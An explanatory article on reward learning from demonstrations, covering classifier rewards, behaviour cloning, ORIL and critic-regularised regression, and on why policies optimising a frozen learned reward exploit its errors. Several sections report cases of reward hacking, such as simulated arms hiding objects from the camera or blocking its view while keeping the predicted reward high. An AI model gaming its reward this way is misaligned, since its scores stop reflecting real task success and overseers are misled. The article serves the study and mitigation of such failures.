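# Learning a reward from a fixed set of demonstrations, and why later optimisation exploits it

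## Learning a reward from demonstrations and then optimising it

Reward learning from demonstrations is a way to train an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, on a task that people find easier to do than to specify exactly. A person or a capable system performs the task a number of times. A learning program uses the recordings to infer a numerical score for behaviour, and the agent then learns to behave in ways that score highly. The method's characteristic problem is that the inferred score is only a proxy for what the demonstrator wanted.

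In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) used a simulated Kinova Jaco arm that moves blocks in a basket 20 centimetres on a side. The aim was to train the arm to perform reliably from stored episodes. For an insertion task they had 8,000 episodes, each 400 steps long and recorded as images of 64 by 64 pixels. They set aside 189 successful episodes as demonstrations and left the other 7,811 unlabelled. Roughly a quarter of the episodes in these tasks succeeded, so the unlabelled set contains thousands of failures and probably well over a thousand successes. The simulator could have graded every episode, but the researchers used its grades only to pick the demonstrations and then discarded them, since a real robot often has no such grader.

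### States, actions, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn to act from a numerical signal. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which for the arm means the angles of its joints and the positions of the blocks. It picks an *action*, here a motor command, according to its *policy*, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number for that step.

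The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal of the whole enterprise as finding the policy π that maximises the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here τ is a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, and H is the length of the task. The subscript on the expectation means that the average is over trajectories that π produces, which may be quite unlike the stored demonstrations.

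Suppose the arm earns 1 for every step at which the block is in place and 0 otherwise. If γ is 1, an arm that completes the insertion at step 150 of a 400-step episode and then leaves the block alone gets a return of 250. It earns nothing before step 150, though some of those early states are better than others. A *value function* reflects this because it gives the expected return from a state onwards under a given policy. A state with the block gripped and lined up has a high value even though its reward is zero. Another version, written Q(s, a), gives the expected return after taking action a in state s, and many algorithms improve a policy by shifting it towards actions with high Q.

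All of this assumes that the reward is given. Stanford's lecture *Conservative Offline RL and Reward Learning* contrasts computer games, where the score can serve as the reward, with robotics, dialogue and driving, where designers often use a proxy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that a program can compute the distance to an object from known positions but needs other evidence to tell whether a cup is clean. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that an optimiser can exploit a hand-written reward function in ways its designer never intended, and it offers demonstrations as an alternative to writing one.

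### Copying the actions

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. *Behaviour cloning* does this with supervised learning, training a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded state. Training usually minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrations, which is the same as making the recorded actions as probable as possible. The 189 insertion episodes supply 75,600 state-action pairs. The method needs no reward and no further use of the robot.

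Behavioural cloning learns the right actions only for states the demonstrator reached. Suppose a cloned policy makes a small error that leaves the gripper slightly to the left of any position in the recordings. The network has not been trained on that situation, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, and the arm drifts further. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy encounters is usually called covariate shift.

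Levine and colleagues restate a classic bound on the mistakes a cloned policy makes. If the policy errs with probability ε per step on the demonstrator's states, the best available guarantee on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If an expert instead labels the states that the learner's own policy visits, the guarantee improves to Hε. With 400 steps and an error rate of one in ten thousand, these terms come to 16 mistakes and 0.04. These are worst-case guarantees, so a given cloned policy may do far better. The better guarantee requires someone to run the imperfect policy and an expert to correct it.

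The quadratic bound assumes that the learner can often match the expert's action exactly, which is reasonable for chess moves or words but not for motor torques. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions the execution error can exceed the training error by a factor that grows exponentially with task length. This holds even in systems where disturbances die away on their own, provided the expert and the imitator are both smooth and deterministic. Richer policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this exponential growth, as can demonstrations that spread widely enough over the possible states. If the system is unstable and the learner has only expert trajectories, no choice of policy or algorithm helps in the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data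 Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes the theorem as a reason to change the data and the form of the policy, since a cleverer learning procedure would not help.

Cloning can still work well in practice. *Physical AI* describes a comparison of six offline algorithms on eight manipulation tasks, in which human demonstrations were enough to solve tasks that the competing reinforcement-learning methods could not. But cloning has a second limitation, which matters in the Jaco case: it cannot distinguish good stored behaviour from bad. If it is trained on all 8,000 episodes, it copies the failures along with the successes, while training it only on the 189 demonstrations leaves the rest of the data unused.

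### Inferring a reward instead

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the demonstrator's goal from the same recordings. It looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be a good choice, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. This is useful when a robot can't copy the demonstrator's motions, perhaps because its joints differ from a human arm's, but can still put the block in the slot. The reward can also be used to score behaviour that no demonstrator produced, including the 7,811 unlabelled episodes.

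However, the demonstrations don't determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's, so fitting the demonstrations can't be enough to identify the intended objective. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, note that different assumptions lead to different reward models from the same behaviour. Two rewards may agree on every recorded state and disagree everywhere else. Learning a reward first doesn't remove the problem of compounding errors either, because the lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues also apply to inverse reinforcement learning if the learner never interacts with the environment.

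One common way to settle on a particular reward is to train a classifier. The recipe has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell states in the demonstrations from states in other data.
2. Use its score for a state as the reward for reaching that state.
3. Optimise a policy to collect as much of this learned reward as possible.

In the Stanford lecture's example, the task is to put a pencil case behind a notebook, and the classifier learns from pictures that someone has sorted into successes and failures. In the Jaco case, nobody has sorted the episodes this way, so the unlabelled ones serve as the negative examples, even though some are successes.

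### The loss, term by term

The standard training objective for such a classifier is the binary cross-entropy loss. Żołna and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_E}\left[-\log R_\psi(s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mathcal{D}_U}\left[-\log\left(1 - R_\psi(s')\right)\right]$$

where D_E is the set of demonstrations, D_U is the unlabelled data, and R_ψ(s) is the classifier's score for a state, always between 0 and 1. Training adjusts ψ, the weights of the network, to make the total small.

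The term over D_E penalises low scores on demonstration states. The penalty is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.1, and it grows without limit as the score approaches zero. The term over D_U symmetrically penalises high scores on unlabelled states. Each term is an average over its own set, so the 189 demonstrations together have the same weight as the 7,811 other episodes, and a single demonstration state has about 41 times the weight of a single unlabelled one.

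A network flexible enough to memorise both sets would drive the loss to its floor by giving 1 to every demonstration state and 0 to every unlabelled state. Where the two sets overlap, it has to compromise. Suppose a state turns up with frequency p_E among the demonstrations and p_U in the unlabelled data. Its contribution to the loss is −p_E log R − p_U log(1 − R), and setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives

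$$R(s) = \frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s) + p_U(s)}$$

A state three times as common among the demonstrations as in the unlabelled data gets 0.75.

The score measures how typical a state is of the demonstrations relative to the unlabelled data, not how well the task is going. Adding a thousand clumsy episodes to the unlabelled data changes the scores, even though the intended objective is the same. A success in the unlabelled data is a false negative, because the loss pushes its score down as if it were a failure. For a state that appears in neither dataset, both frequencies are zero and the formula is undefined, so the network's output depends on how it generalises.

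### Offline or online, frozen or updated

Step three of the recipe doesn't specify where the policy's experience comes from. In *online* optimisation, the agent runs its current policy, records what happens, improves the policy and runs it again. In *offline* optimisation, it learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and doesn't act until training is over. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as difficult because it requires answering "what if" questions. To do better than the recorded behaviour, a policy has to act differently, and the records may not show what would have followed.

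Whether to keep training the classifier during optimisation is a separate choice. A *frozen* classifier stays fixed while the policy trains against it. An *updated* classifier is trained further during optimisation, with the policy's latest behaviour among its examples, as in adversarial imitation, where policy and classifier train in alternation. This kind of updating requires interaction, because somebody has to run the policy to find out what it does. Interaction doesn't require updating, though, since a frozen classifier can also reward a policy that is collecting new experience. Language-model training often works this way. In the procedure that Sun and van der Schaar describe, developers fit a reward model to human comparisons between responses, freeze it, and then optimise the language model on its scores, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

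Given what interaction offers, the reasons for doing without it need spelling out. Levine and colleagues point to expense in robotics, education and healthcare, and to danger in driving and healthcare, where letting a half-trained policy treat patients is out of the question. For physical robots *Physical AI* adds time, wear and the labour of resetting the scene after each attempt. It gives a sense of scale with QT-Opt, a project in which seven robot arms made more than 580,000 grasp attempts over roughly 800 robot-hours. That was a favourable case, since a camera could check each grasp and dropping the object back into the bin reset the task. Washing a cup allows neither shortcut. Stored data, by contrast, already exist, and one archive can serve many tasks. (The same project also shows what fresh experience can buy: a further 28,000 grasps, made by the policy then in training, raised success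 on unfamiliar objects from 87% to 96%.)

The dispute is over whether a reward learned from fixed data can be trusted once a policy starts optimising it, and how to correct it if not. The Stanford lecture warns that reinforcement learning will seek out states the classifier rates highly, and that these may just be states missing from its training data. Żołna and colleagues, whose method ORIL learns both the reward and the policy from stored data, report that it beat behaviour cloning on most of their simulated tasks. Whether the reward can be trusted depends largely on how far the policy can move from the data used to learn it. Researchers have pursued three remedies: keeping the policy close to the stored data, building a fixed classifier that is harder to fool, and updating the classifier on the policy's own behaviour.

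## Why a classifier trained once can be exploited

Stanford's lecture warns that reinforcement learning may seek out states missing from the classifier's training data. This risk follows from the loss. Minimising it determines the best score only for states in the data, so other states can receive any score, and nothing stops the policy from visiting them.

### Where the ideal score comes from, and where it runs out

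Let D(s) be the classifier's score and D*(s) the ideal score derived earlier, p_E/(p_E + p_U). Rearranging gives D*/(1 − D*) = p_E/p_U, so the classifier is in effect estimating a ratio of two densities. The formula assumes balanced classes, meaning that the demonstrations and the unlabelled data carry equal weight in training.

The balancing changes the scores but not their order. If training drew states at random from all 8,000 insertion episodes, only 189 of those episodes would be demonstrations, and a state three times as common in the demonstrations as in the other episodes would score about 0.07 instead of 0.75.

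Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved the same formula for a classifier that tells real images from the output of an image generator. They note that the classifier needn't be defined at points that neither source produces. This is harmless in their setting because the generator's current output is one of the two sources. With a frozen classifier, p_U describes old data, so the policy's new behaviour can fall at points that neither source produced.

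A network that gives 0.02 to a state no episode reached and a network that gives it 0.97 fit the data equally well, and extrapolation can easily produce a score higher than any in the data. For example, a very simple classifier might look only at a block's position x along the 20-centimetre basket. If the demonstrations mostly leave the block near 10 cm and the unlabelled episodes mostly leave it near 5 cm, training might settle on a score of σ(x − 7.5), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This gives sensible scores of 0.08 at 5 cm and 0.92 at 10 cm. At 18 cm, where no episode put the block, the score is 0.99997, because the classifier has learned that further right is better and had no data there to correct it.

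### Four separate faults

A trained classifier can fail in four ways: it can give arbitrary scores outside the support of its training data, memorise the demonstrations, rely on incidental cues, or learn from false negatives.

Memorising is a risk because the formula for D* uses true frequencies, which nobody has. In a finite collection of camera images hardly any frame occurs twice, so the two sets barely overlap and nothing forces the network to give intermediate scores. Żołna and colleagues observe that a reward model with very few demonstrations can get a perfect score by memorising them. The risk is high in some of their tasks, such as the one in which a simulated fish swims to a target, which has a single demonstration. A classifier that has memorised its demonstrations gives almost no reward for a new success, so the policy has little to learn from.

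Incidental cues are differences between the two datasets that have nothing to do with the task. Perhaps someone recorded the demonstrations under a different lamp or with the camera slightly turned, or they are shorter than the other episodes and the classifier can infer how much time has passed. Żołna and colleagues describe a neat check. At the very start of an episode the arm hasn't done anything meaningful yet, so a classifier that can already pick out the demonstrations must be using something irrelevant. (An easy starting arrangement of the blocks would do.)

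A reward that relies on such cues doesn't always produce bad behaviour. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined reward models fitted to an expert's episodes in small gridworlds and Atari games. In one gridworld, adding a second goal block distorted the model's outputs, yet an agent trained on them still learned a good policy. The paper also describes a changed environment in which the learned reward would lead the agent to an object that destroys the goal, leaving it with a true return of zero.

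False negatives do less damage to an ideal classifier than one might expect. Suppose a fraction α of the unlabelled states comes from successes that look just like the demonstrations. For a state that only successful episodes reach, p_U equals α p_E, and the ideal score is

$$D^*(s) = \frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s) + \alpha\, p_E(s)} = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha}$$

In the insertion data, α is roughly a quarter, so the score falls from 1 to about 0.8. States more typical of success still score above states more typical of failure, though the false negatives narrow the gap. The main problem is that a flexible network can learn the individual successful frames in the unlabelled data and push each one's score towards zero.

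### What held-out data can reveal

The usual way to test a classifier is to hold back some data during training and check its accuracy on them afterwards. If the training demonstrations score near 1 and the held-back demonstrations score much lower, the network has memorised particular recordings. The researcher has to hold back whole episodes, because neighbouring frames of the same episode are nearly identical, but the fish task has no episodes to spare.

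Testing on ordinary held-out data doesn't reveal the other faults. If the same lamp appears in every demonstration, it also appears in the held-out ones, so a classifier that responds to the lamp will score very well until someone tests it on demonstrations recorded under different conditions. Unlabelled episodes are counted as failures in the held-out set too, so a classifier that correctly recognises a success among them is marked wrong, and finding these false negatives requires someone to grade episodes by hand. A test set drawn from the same sources also doesn't contain states outside the support of the training data.

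In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robots to show how far a good test score can mislead. They learned rewards by training a model to predict which of two trajectories the labeller prefers. The labels came from a known true reward, and each task had 52,326 distinct comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

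| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the bad policy scores higher on the learned reward than the good one does, by 45.0 to 3.4 in the reaching task, so reinforcement learning did not fail to optimise the learned reward.

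The reward learned for the feeding robot had the same flaw as the block classifier above. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth predicted success about as well as the distance between them. The reward used the signed difference, and the policy moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the model correctly ranked an arm that folds up below an arm that reaches the target, but it gave a very high score to an arm that folds up and spins. Removing the irrelevant inputs, such as joint velocities, greatly improved the reaching policy but improved test accuracy only slightly. Across all their experiments, Tien and colleagues found little relation between validation error and the quality of the resulting policy.

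These rewards were learned from comparisons, not from a classifier of demonstrations, so the success rates don't carry over. But held-out accuracy misses the problem in both cases because the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, while the policy moves outside it.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

A small example shows the whole failure. Suppose there are only three states. In A the goal is reached, in B the agent is wandering, and C is some other state in which nothing useful happens. The demonstrations are 90% A and 10% B, the unlabelled data are 10% A and 90% B, and neither contains C. The ideal scores are

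$$D^*(A) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.9, \qquad D^*(B) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9} = 0.1$$

and C has no ideal score. Suppose the network happens to give it 0.97.

The classifier labels 90% of held-out states correctly, which is the best possible when the two datasets overlap like this, and the score of C doesn't affect that figure. When the scores are used as rewards for 100 steps, the demonstrator earns an average of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 per step, or 82 in total. A policy that goes to A and stays there earns 90, so optimisation could in principle improve on the demonstrator. But the policy that maximises the learned reward stays in C, where it earns 97 and accomplishes nothing.

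An error at C matters only if it raises C's score above A's 0.9. If the network had scored C at 0.89, a policy able to reach A would have stayed there. But a real task has an enormous number of unseen states. Suppose the policy can reach 1,000 of them, and each has an independent 1% chance of scoring above 0.9. Someone who sampled these states at random would find an inflated score about once in a hundred tries and might call the classifier reliable. An optimiser, however, needs only one such state, and the chance that at least one exists is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%.

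The same point has a short proof. Let r be the intended reward and r̂ the learned one, let a* be the best option under r, and let â be the option with the highest learned reward. The loss from choosing â splits into three parts:

$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) = \big[r(a^*) - \hat r(a^*)\big] + \big[\hat r(a^*) - \hat r(\hat a)\big] + \big[\hat r(\hat a) - r(\hat a)\big]$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because â has the highest learned reward. So the loss is at most the amount by which the model underrates the best option plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. If the intended reward is 1 in A and 0 elsewhere, these amounts are 0.1 and 0.97, which gives a bound of 1.07. The actual loss is 1 per step. The bound doesn't depend on the average error over the states the demonstrator visits, which is only 0.1. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses the same kind of argument to bound the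 loss of a policy that always takes the highest-rated action by the model's largest error over the actions it might take. Options that appear in the data can also be overrated if they appear rarely. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a choice between a good option with many samples and a poor one with very few. The poor option can win because of random fluctuation in its samples.

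McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found something very like state C in a gridworld with two rooms joined by a small doorway. The agent was supposed to stay in the inside room. They trained a reward network on comparisons of an agent's behaviour while that agent was also training. The agent mostly stayed inside, so the outside room hardly appeared in the data, and the network gave spuriously high rewards to some states there. When they froze the reward and trained new agents on it from scratch, some did better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. This problem was not visible in the original agent's behaviour, which was good. Averaging five separately trained reward networks removed the failures in this gridworld.

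They also found that giving the original agent more practice could make the frozen reward worse. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they compared agents with between one million and eight million steps of practice while the reward was being learned. The more practised agents ran better, but new agents trained on the rewards learned alongside them did worse. They think this is likely because almost all of the most practised agent's recorded behaviour was good, so the reward model had little evidence about how to get from bad behaviour to good. They found no significant effect of this kind in the gridworld.

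In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising an imperfect reward backfires in small artificial environments, including gridworlds, random transition tables and trees. They made proxies by mixing a randomly drawn true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions, then optimised the proxies with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases the true return rose and then fell, which they describe as common but not universal. The rate could be higher or lower for a classifier trained on demonstrations, because its large errors, unlike those of the random mixtures, are concentrated where data are missing.

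Their explanation for the rise and fall is geometric. A policy's return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of how often it visits each pair times the reward there. Each policy can therefore be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visiting frequencies, and the achievable points fill a solid with flat sides and a finite number of corners. Optimising a reward means moving through this solid in the reward's direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, the first movement almost always improves both returns. Eventually the path reaches a side and must turn along it, and the new direction may lower the true return while still raising the proxy return. In the three-state example, an agent that starts by wandering improves both returns when it learns to reach A, and only later discovers C.

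The outcome therefore depends on the amount of optimisation as well as the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected faulty rewards with human feedback and then trained new policies on the repaired rewards. Most of these rewards still worked, but in a simulated blood-glucose task, performance got worse when the new policy trained for substantially longer than the policy used during the repair.

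The policy must also reach C to exploit the classifier. An agent that interacts with its environment can reach C by chance, receive the reward of 0.97 and learn to return. A purely offline learner such as ORIL uses the classifier's scores only at stored states, and no stored episode enters C. It can still overestimate the value of actions whose results are not in its data, but that error is in the value function, not the classifier.

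### Reward delusion, and the opposite problem

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) uses the term *reward delusion* for a learned reward that is far too high in states its training data don't cover. The paper demonstrates this with supervised reward learning, in which a network learns to predict reward from states labelled with their correct rewards. Because the data contain no false negatives and the network doesn't have to tell demonstrations apart from other behaviour, the experiment isolates the problem of extrapolation.

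Xu and Denil used three simulated tasks: moving a two-legged walker forward, lifting a banana-shaped object with a Jaco arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one with the same arm. They collected 50 labelled trajectories each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. These came from every stage of an agent's training, so they included both incompetent and expert behaviour. Xu and Denil then trained new policies on the learned rewards. The reward networks saw camera images, but the policies had direct access to positions and joint angles, so that poor vision in the policy would not confound the results.

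The policies still exploited the learned reward. The walker stood still in a walking pose. In the lifting task, the arm moved its gripper out of the camera's view and dropped the object, and the predicted reward stayed high. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. Xu and Denil also tried using the lowest prediction from several independently trained networks as a more cautious reward. On the walker, this did better at first but then deteriorated, because none of the networks was reliable in the states the policy had reached.

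The same paper documents the opposite problem in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which labels all of the policy's latest behaviour as negative. This is reasonable early on, when the policy performs poorly. Once the policy starts to succeed, many of the negatives are successes, and the classifier can only keep separating them from the demonstrations by using irrelevant details of the recordings.

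Xu and Denil tracked how the classifier labelled fixed sets of episodes while a policy learned to lift. The classifier kept recognising the demonstrations it had trained on and correctly rejected a set of held-out failures throughout. But it accepted fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations as training continued, so by the end it was recognising particular recordings rather than successful lifting. Without heavy image augmentation (random cropping, flipping and colour changes), the classifier overfitted from the start and the policy didn't learn to lift. With augmentation, the policy learned to lift, but on stacking the classifier began to overfit after about 10 million steps. Xu and Denil also changed the shapes of objects not involved in the task between the demonstrations and the policy's environment, which gave the classifier an easy but irrelevant cue. GAIL then did worse than a version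 that treats the policy's behaviour as unlabelled instead of negative.

Whether the learned reward is too high or too low depends on the negative examples. A reward trained without negatives from the policy's own behaviour can be far too high in new states, while one trained with all of that behaviour as negatives can become too low everywhere except on its training examples. Xu and Denil measured both errors in the lifting task. Plain supervised reward learning overestimated the reward, adding a classifier with the agent's experience as negatives underestimated it, and the resulting policies were similarly poor. Their remedy is positive-unlabelled learning, which allows for successes among the unlabelled examples.

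### A good fit with a bad policy

More data of the same kind don't necessarily help, as a theorem in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows. The paper studies a one-step problem in which a policy chooses an action, and the reward is a weighted sum of the action's known features, with unknown weights. The data are n comparisons between pairs of actions. A person prefers action 1 to action 0 with probability σ(r₁ − r₀), so they usually choose the better action when the rewards are far apart and choose almost at random when they are close. The learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood, which means minimising a cross-entropy loss like the classifier's.

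With high probability, the average squared error of the predicted reward differences, taken over the pairs in the data, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. But Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy that takes the highest-rated action can still do badly. They construct a problem with four actions, and a way of choosing the pairs, in which that policy's expected reward is at least 0.1 below the best policy's for every n above 1.

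The idea of the proof is that one pair of actions is compared only once, however many times the others are. A mistake of fixed size about this pair adds only about 1/n to the average squared error, so the fit still looks better and better. Suppose the true difference within the pair is 1. The single answer is then wrong with probability 1/(1 + e), about 27%, and if the policy acts on it the expected loss is about 0.27 whatever n is. (These numbers only illustrate the mechanism.)

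The theorem shows only that such a case exists, and it concerns comparisons rather than demonstrations. State C is, if anything, a harder case, because the data contain no evidence about it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for language models. A reward model fitted to the starting model's responses is a statistically inconsistent estimate for the model that training produces, so collecting more of those responses may not eliminate the error.

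Zhu and colleagues also prove that a more cautious method fixes their example. It lowers each option's estimated reward by more when the data include fewer observations of that option, then picks the option with the highest result. In the same four-action problem, its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They see this as a justification for regularisation, the common practice of penalising a policy for moving away from a reference policy. The guarantee depends on the data covering good behaviour, since the method can't discover an excellent option that nobody has tried.

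Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make precise what such a penalty achieves. Let π₀ be a base policy, R the intended reward and R̃ the learned one, with correlation r > 0 over the states and actions that π₀ visits. For any policy π that stays within those states and actions,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

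Here J is the average reward per step (with later steps discounted), each σ is a standard deviation under π₀, and χ² measures how far π's visiting frequencies are from those of π₀. If the gain in learned reward is larger than a penalty for this distance, the intended reward is guaranteed to increase too. The penalty is smaller when the two rewards agree more closely.

If π₀ is the demonstrator in the three-state example, the learned scores (0.9 and 0.1) and the intended rewards (1 and 0) are perfectly correlated on A and B, so r is 1 and the penalty is zero. Any policy that stays within A and B and raises its learned reward also does better at the task. A policy that enters C violates the theorem's condition, so the guarantee no longer applies, despite the perfect correlation on A and B. Regularisation keeps the policy where some evidence supports the learned reward. It doesn't correct the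 score of C or the errors caused by false negatives and incidental cues. Those errors lower r, which leaves less room for safe improvement.

The form of the penalty matters too. Language-model training usually penalises KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the old ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail completely when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare. A policy can then produce an output with enormous reward x a fraction c/x of the time. This raises the average reward by about c, but as x grows the KL penalty approaches zero, and the true quality can stay no better than at the start. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, a KL penalty does allow real improvement.

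A classifier's score lies between 0 and 1, which rules out this runaway case. But the designer can remove that bound by transforming the score. Xu and Denil's version of GAIL uses −log(1 − D) as the reward, which is 2.3 for a score of 0.9, 13.8 for a score of 0.999999, and has no upper limit. Even an untransformed score prevents only the extreme version of the problem, because C needed just 0.97 to beat A.

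## ORIL: learning the reward and the policy from stored data alone

Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain published Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL) in November 2020. ORIL trains a classifier and a policy on stored episodes. The policy never acts during training, so training never involves state C from the last section. However, the classifier can still score states in the data incorrectly, and the value function can assign incorrect values to actions outside the data.

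### The classifier and its guards

ORIL's classifier starts from the cross-entropy loss given earlier. It takes only the state as input, not the action. For the arm, the state consists of two camera images and the joint readings. By default, ORIL adjusts the loss with positive-unlabelled learning, Xu and Denil's remedy for false negatives. A variant instead uses TRAIL, which turns the start-of-episode check described earlier into a penalty applied to the first ten steps.

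Every version uses two more measures against overfitting. One is heavy image augmentation, which Żołna and colleagues added to stop the classifier from memorising a small set of demonstrations. Augmentation keeps changing the frames, which makes them much harder to memorise.

The other guard is to train the classifier on only half of the unlabelled episodes, although the policy later learns from all of them. Training pushes the scores of those episodes towards zero, including any successes among them. If the classifier then labelled only the same episodes, the policy might receive little more than memorised zeros as rewards. The classifier hasn't been trained to give low scores to successes in the other half, so they can still score highly if they resemble the demonstrations. The researchers tried a few alternatives and found that this split was enough to prevent overconfident reward estimates.

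The classifier then scores every stored state, in the demonstrations and in both halves of the unlabelled data. Each score becomes the reward for its step, so the archive has the same form as any other dataset for offline reinforcement learning.

The published algorithm trains the classifier and the policy together, but Żołna and colleagues report similar performance when the classifier is fully trained first. Even when the two are trained together, the classifier is not updated in the sense used here, because its negative examples always come from stored episodes and never from the new policy's behaviour.

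### Copying only the better actions

The policy learns by critic-regularised regression (CRR), an algorithm from Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*. It trains a policy π together with a *critic*, which is a network that estimates Q(s, a). For each stored step, training moves the critic's estimate towards

$$R_\psi(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s_{t+1}, a)\right]$$

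which is the learned reward for the state the stored action led to, plus the discounted value of carrying on from there under the current policy. (The actual critic predicts a distribution of returns, not just the average.) The policy then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big[Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, a'_i)\big]\,\big(-\log \pi(a_i|s_i)\big), \qquad a'_i \sim \pi(\cdot|s_i)$$

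The sum runs over all N stored steps, from both the demonstrations and the unlabelled data. The −log π term is the behaviour-cloning loss. The indicator 𝕀 equals 1 if the critic assigns a higher value to the stored action than to an action a′ sampled from the current policy, and 0 otherwise. If it were always 1, the method would be behaviour cloning on all the data.

Suppose the arm is holding a block just above the slot. In one stored episode it lowers the block, which leads to a state with a score of 0.2 and a future value of 50. With γ at 0.99, the critic's target for that action is 0.2 + 0.99 × 50 = 49.7. In another episode the gripper opens too early, and the target is 19.9. If the policy samples an action a′ worth 35, the loss makes lowering the block more probable, and the early release contributes nothing to it. As the policy improves, a′ tends to get better, so a stored action needs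 a higher value before the loss makes it more probable.

The filter works on single steps, so an episode that ends in failure can still contribute its good early actions. It can also reject most of the stored actions. Wang and colleagues found that only 10% to 12% passed on Humanoid Run, a simulated running task, even with true rewards.

The indicator depends only on which Q is larger. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change that, so the classifier's scores don't need to have the right scale. This helps with false negatives, which tend to squeeze the scores together more than they reorder them, as the last section showed.

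More important for exploitation, every term in CRR's policy loss contains a stored action. Suppose the critic gives an absurdly high value to a motor command that no episode contains. An ordinary actor-critic method would train the policy to issue that command, but CRR has no term that does so. The inflated value can still lead the policy to copy the wrong stored actions, because it can feed into the critic's targets and can make a good stored action compare badly if the policy samples the bad command. Wang and colleagues also found that value overestimation tended to make CRR copy more inferior actions as training went on.

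Wang and colleagues proved that CRR restricts the policy to actions in the data when the states and actions can be listed in a table. With neural networks, this is only a tendency. The trained policy will have to act in some new states when it runs, but nothing in its training has pushed it to seek out states that the classifier overrates.

### Where the stored episodes came from

ORIL's unlabelled data were of mixed quality, not purely random. Each of the four arm tasks had 8,000 episodes. Wang and colleagues say the arm data came from three training runs of a reinforcement-learning agent that had also learned from human demonstrations. The unlabelled episodes therefore include clumsy attempts, near misses and competent performances.

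Żołna and colleagues counted an episode as successful if the task was solved for at least half of its steps, and reported that about 25% of episodes succeeded. They then selected each successful episode as a demonstration with probability 1/16. This gave 161 demonstrations for putting a block in a box, 189 each for insertion and sliding, and 298 for stacking a toy banana.

These counts don't fit the 25% success rate very well. A quarter of 8,000 episodes is 2,000 successes, and one in sixteen of those is 125 demonstrations. Stack Banana's 298 demonstrations would require nearly 4,800 successes, or about 60% of the episodes. The same calculation gives about 32% for Box and about 38% for the other two tasks. So the 25% may be only approximate, and the stored data were probably better than it suggests, especially for Stack Banana.

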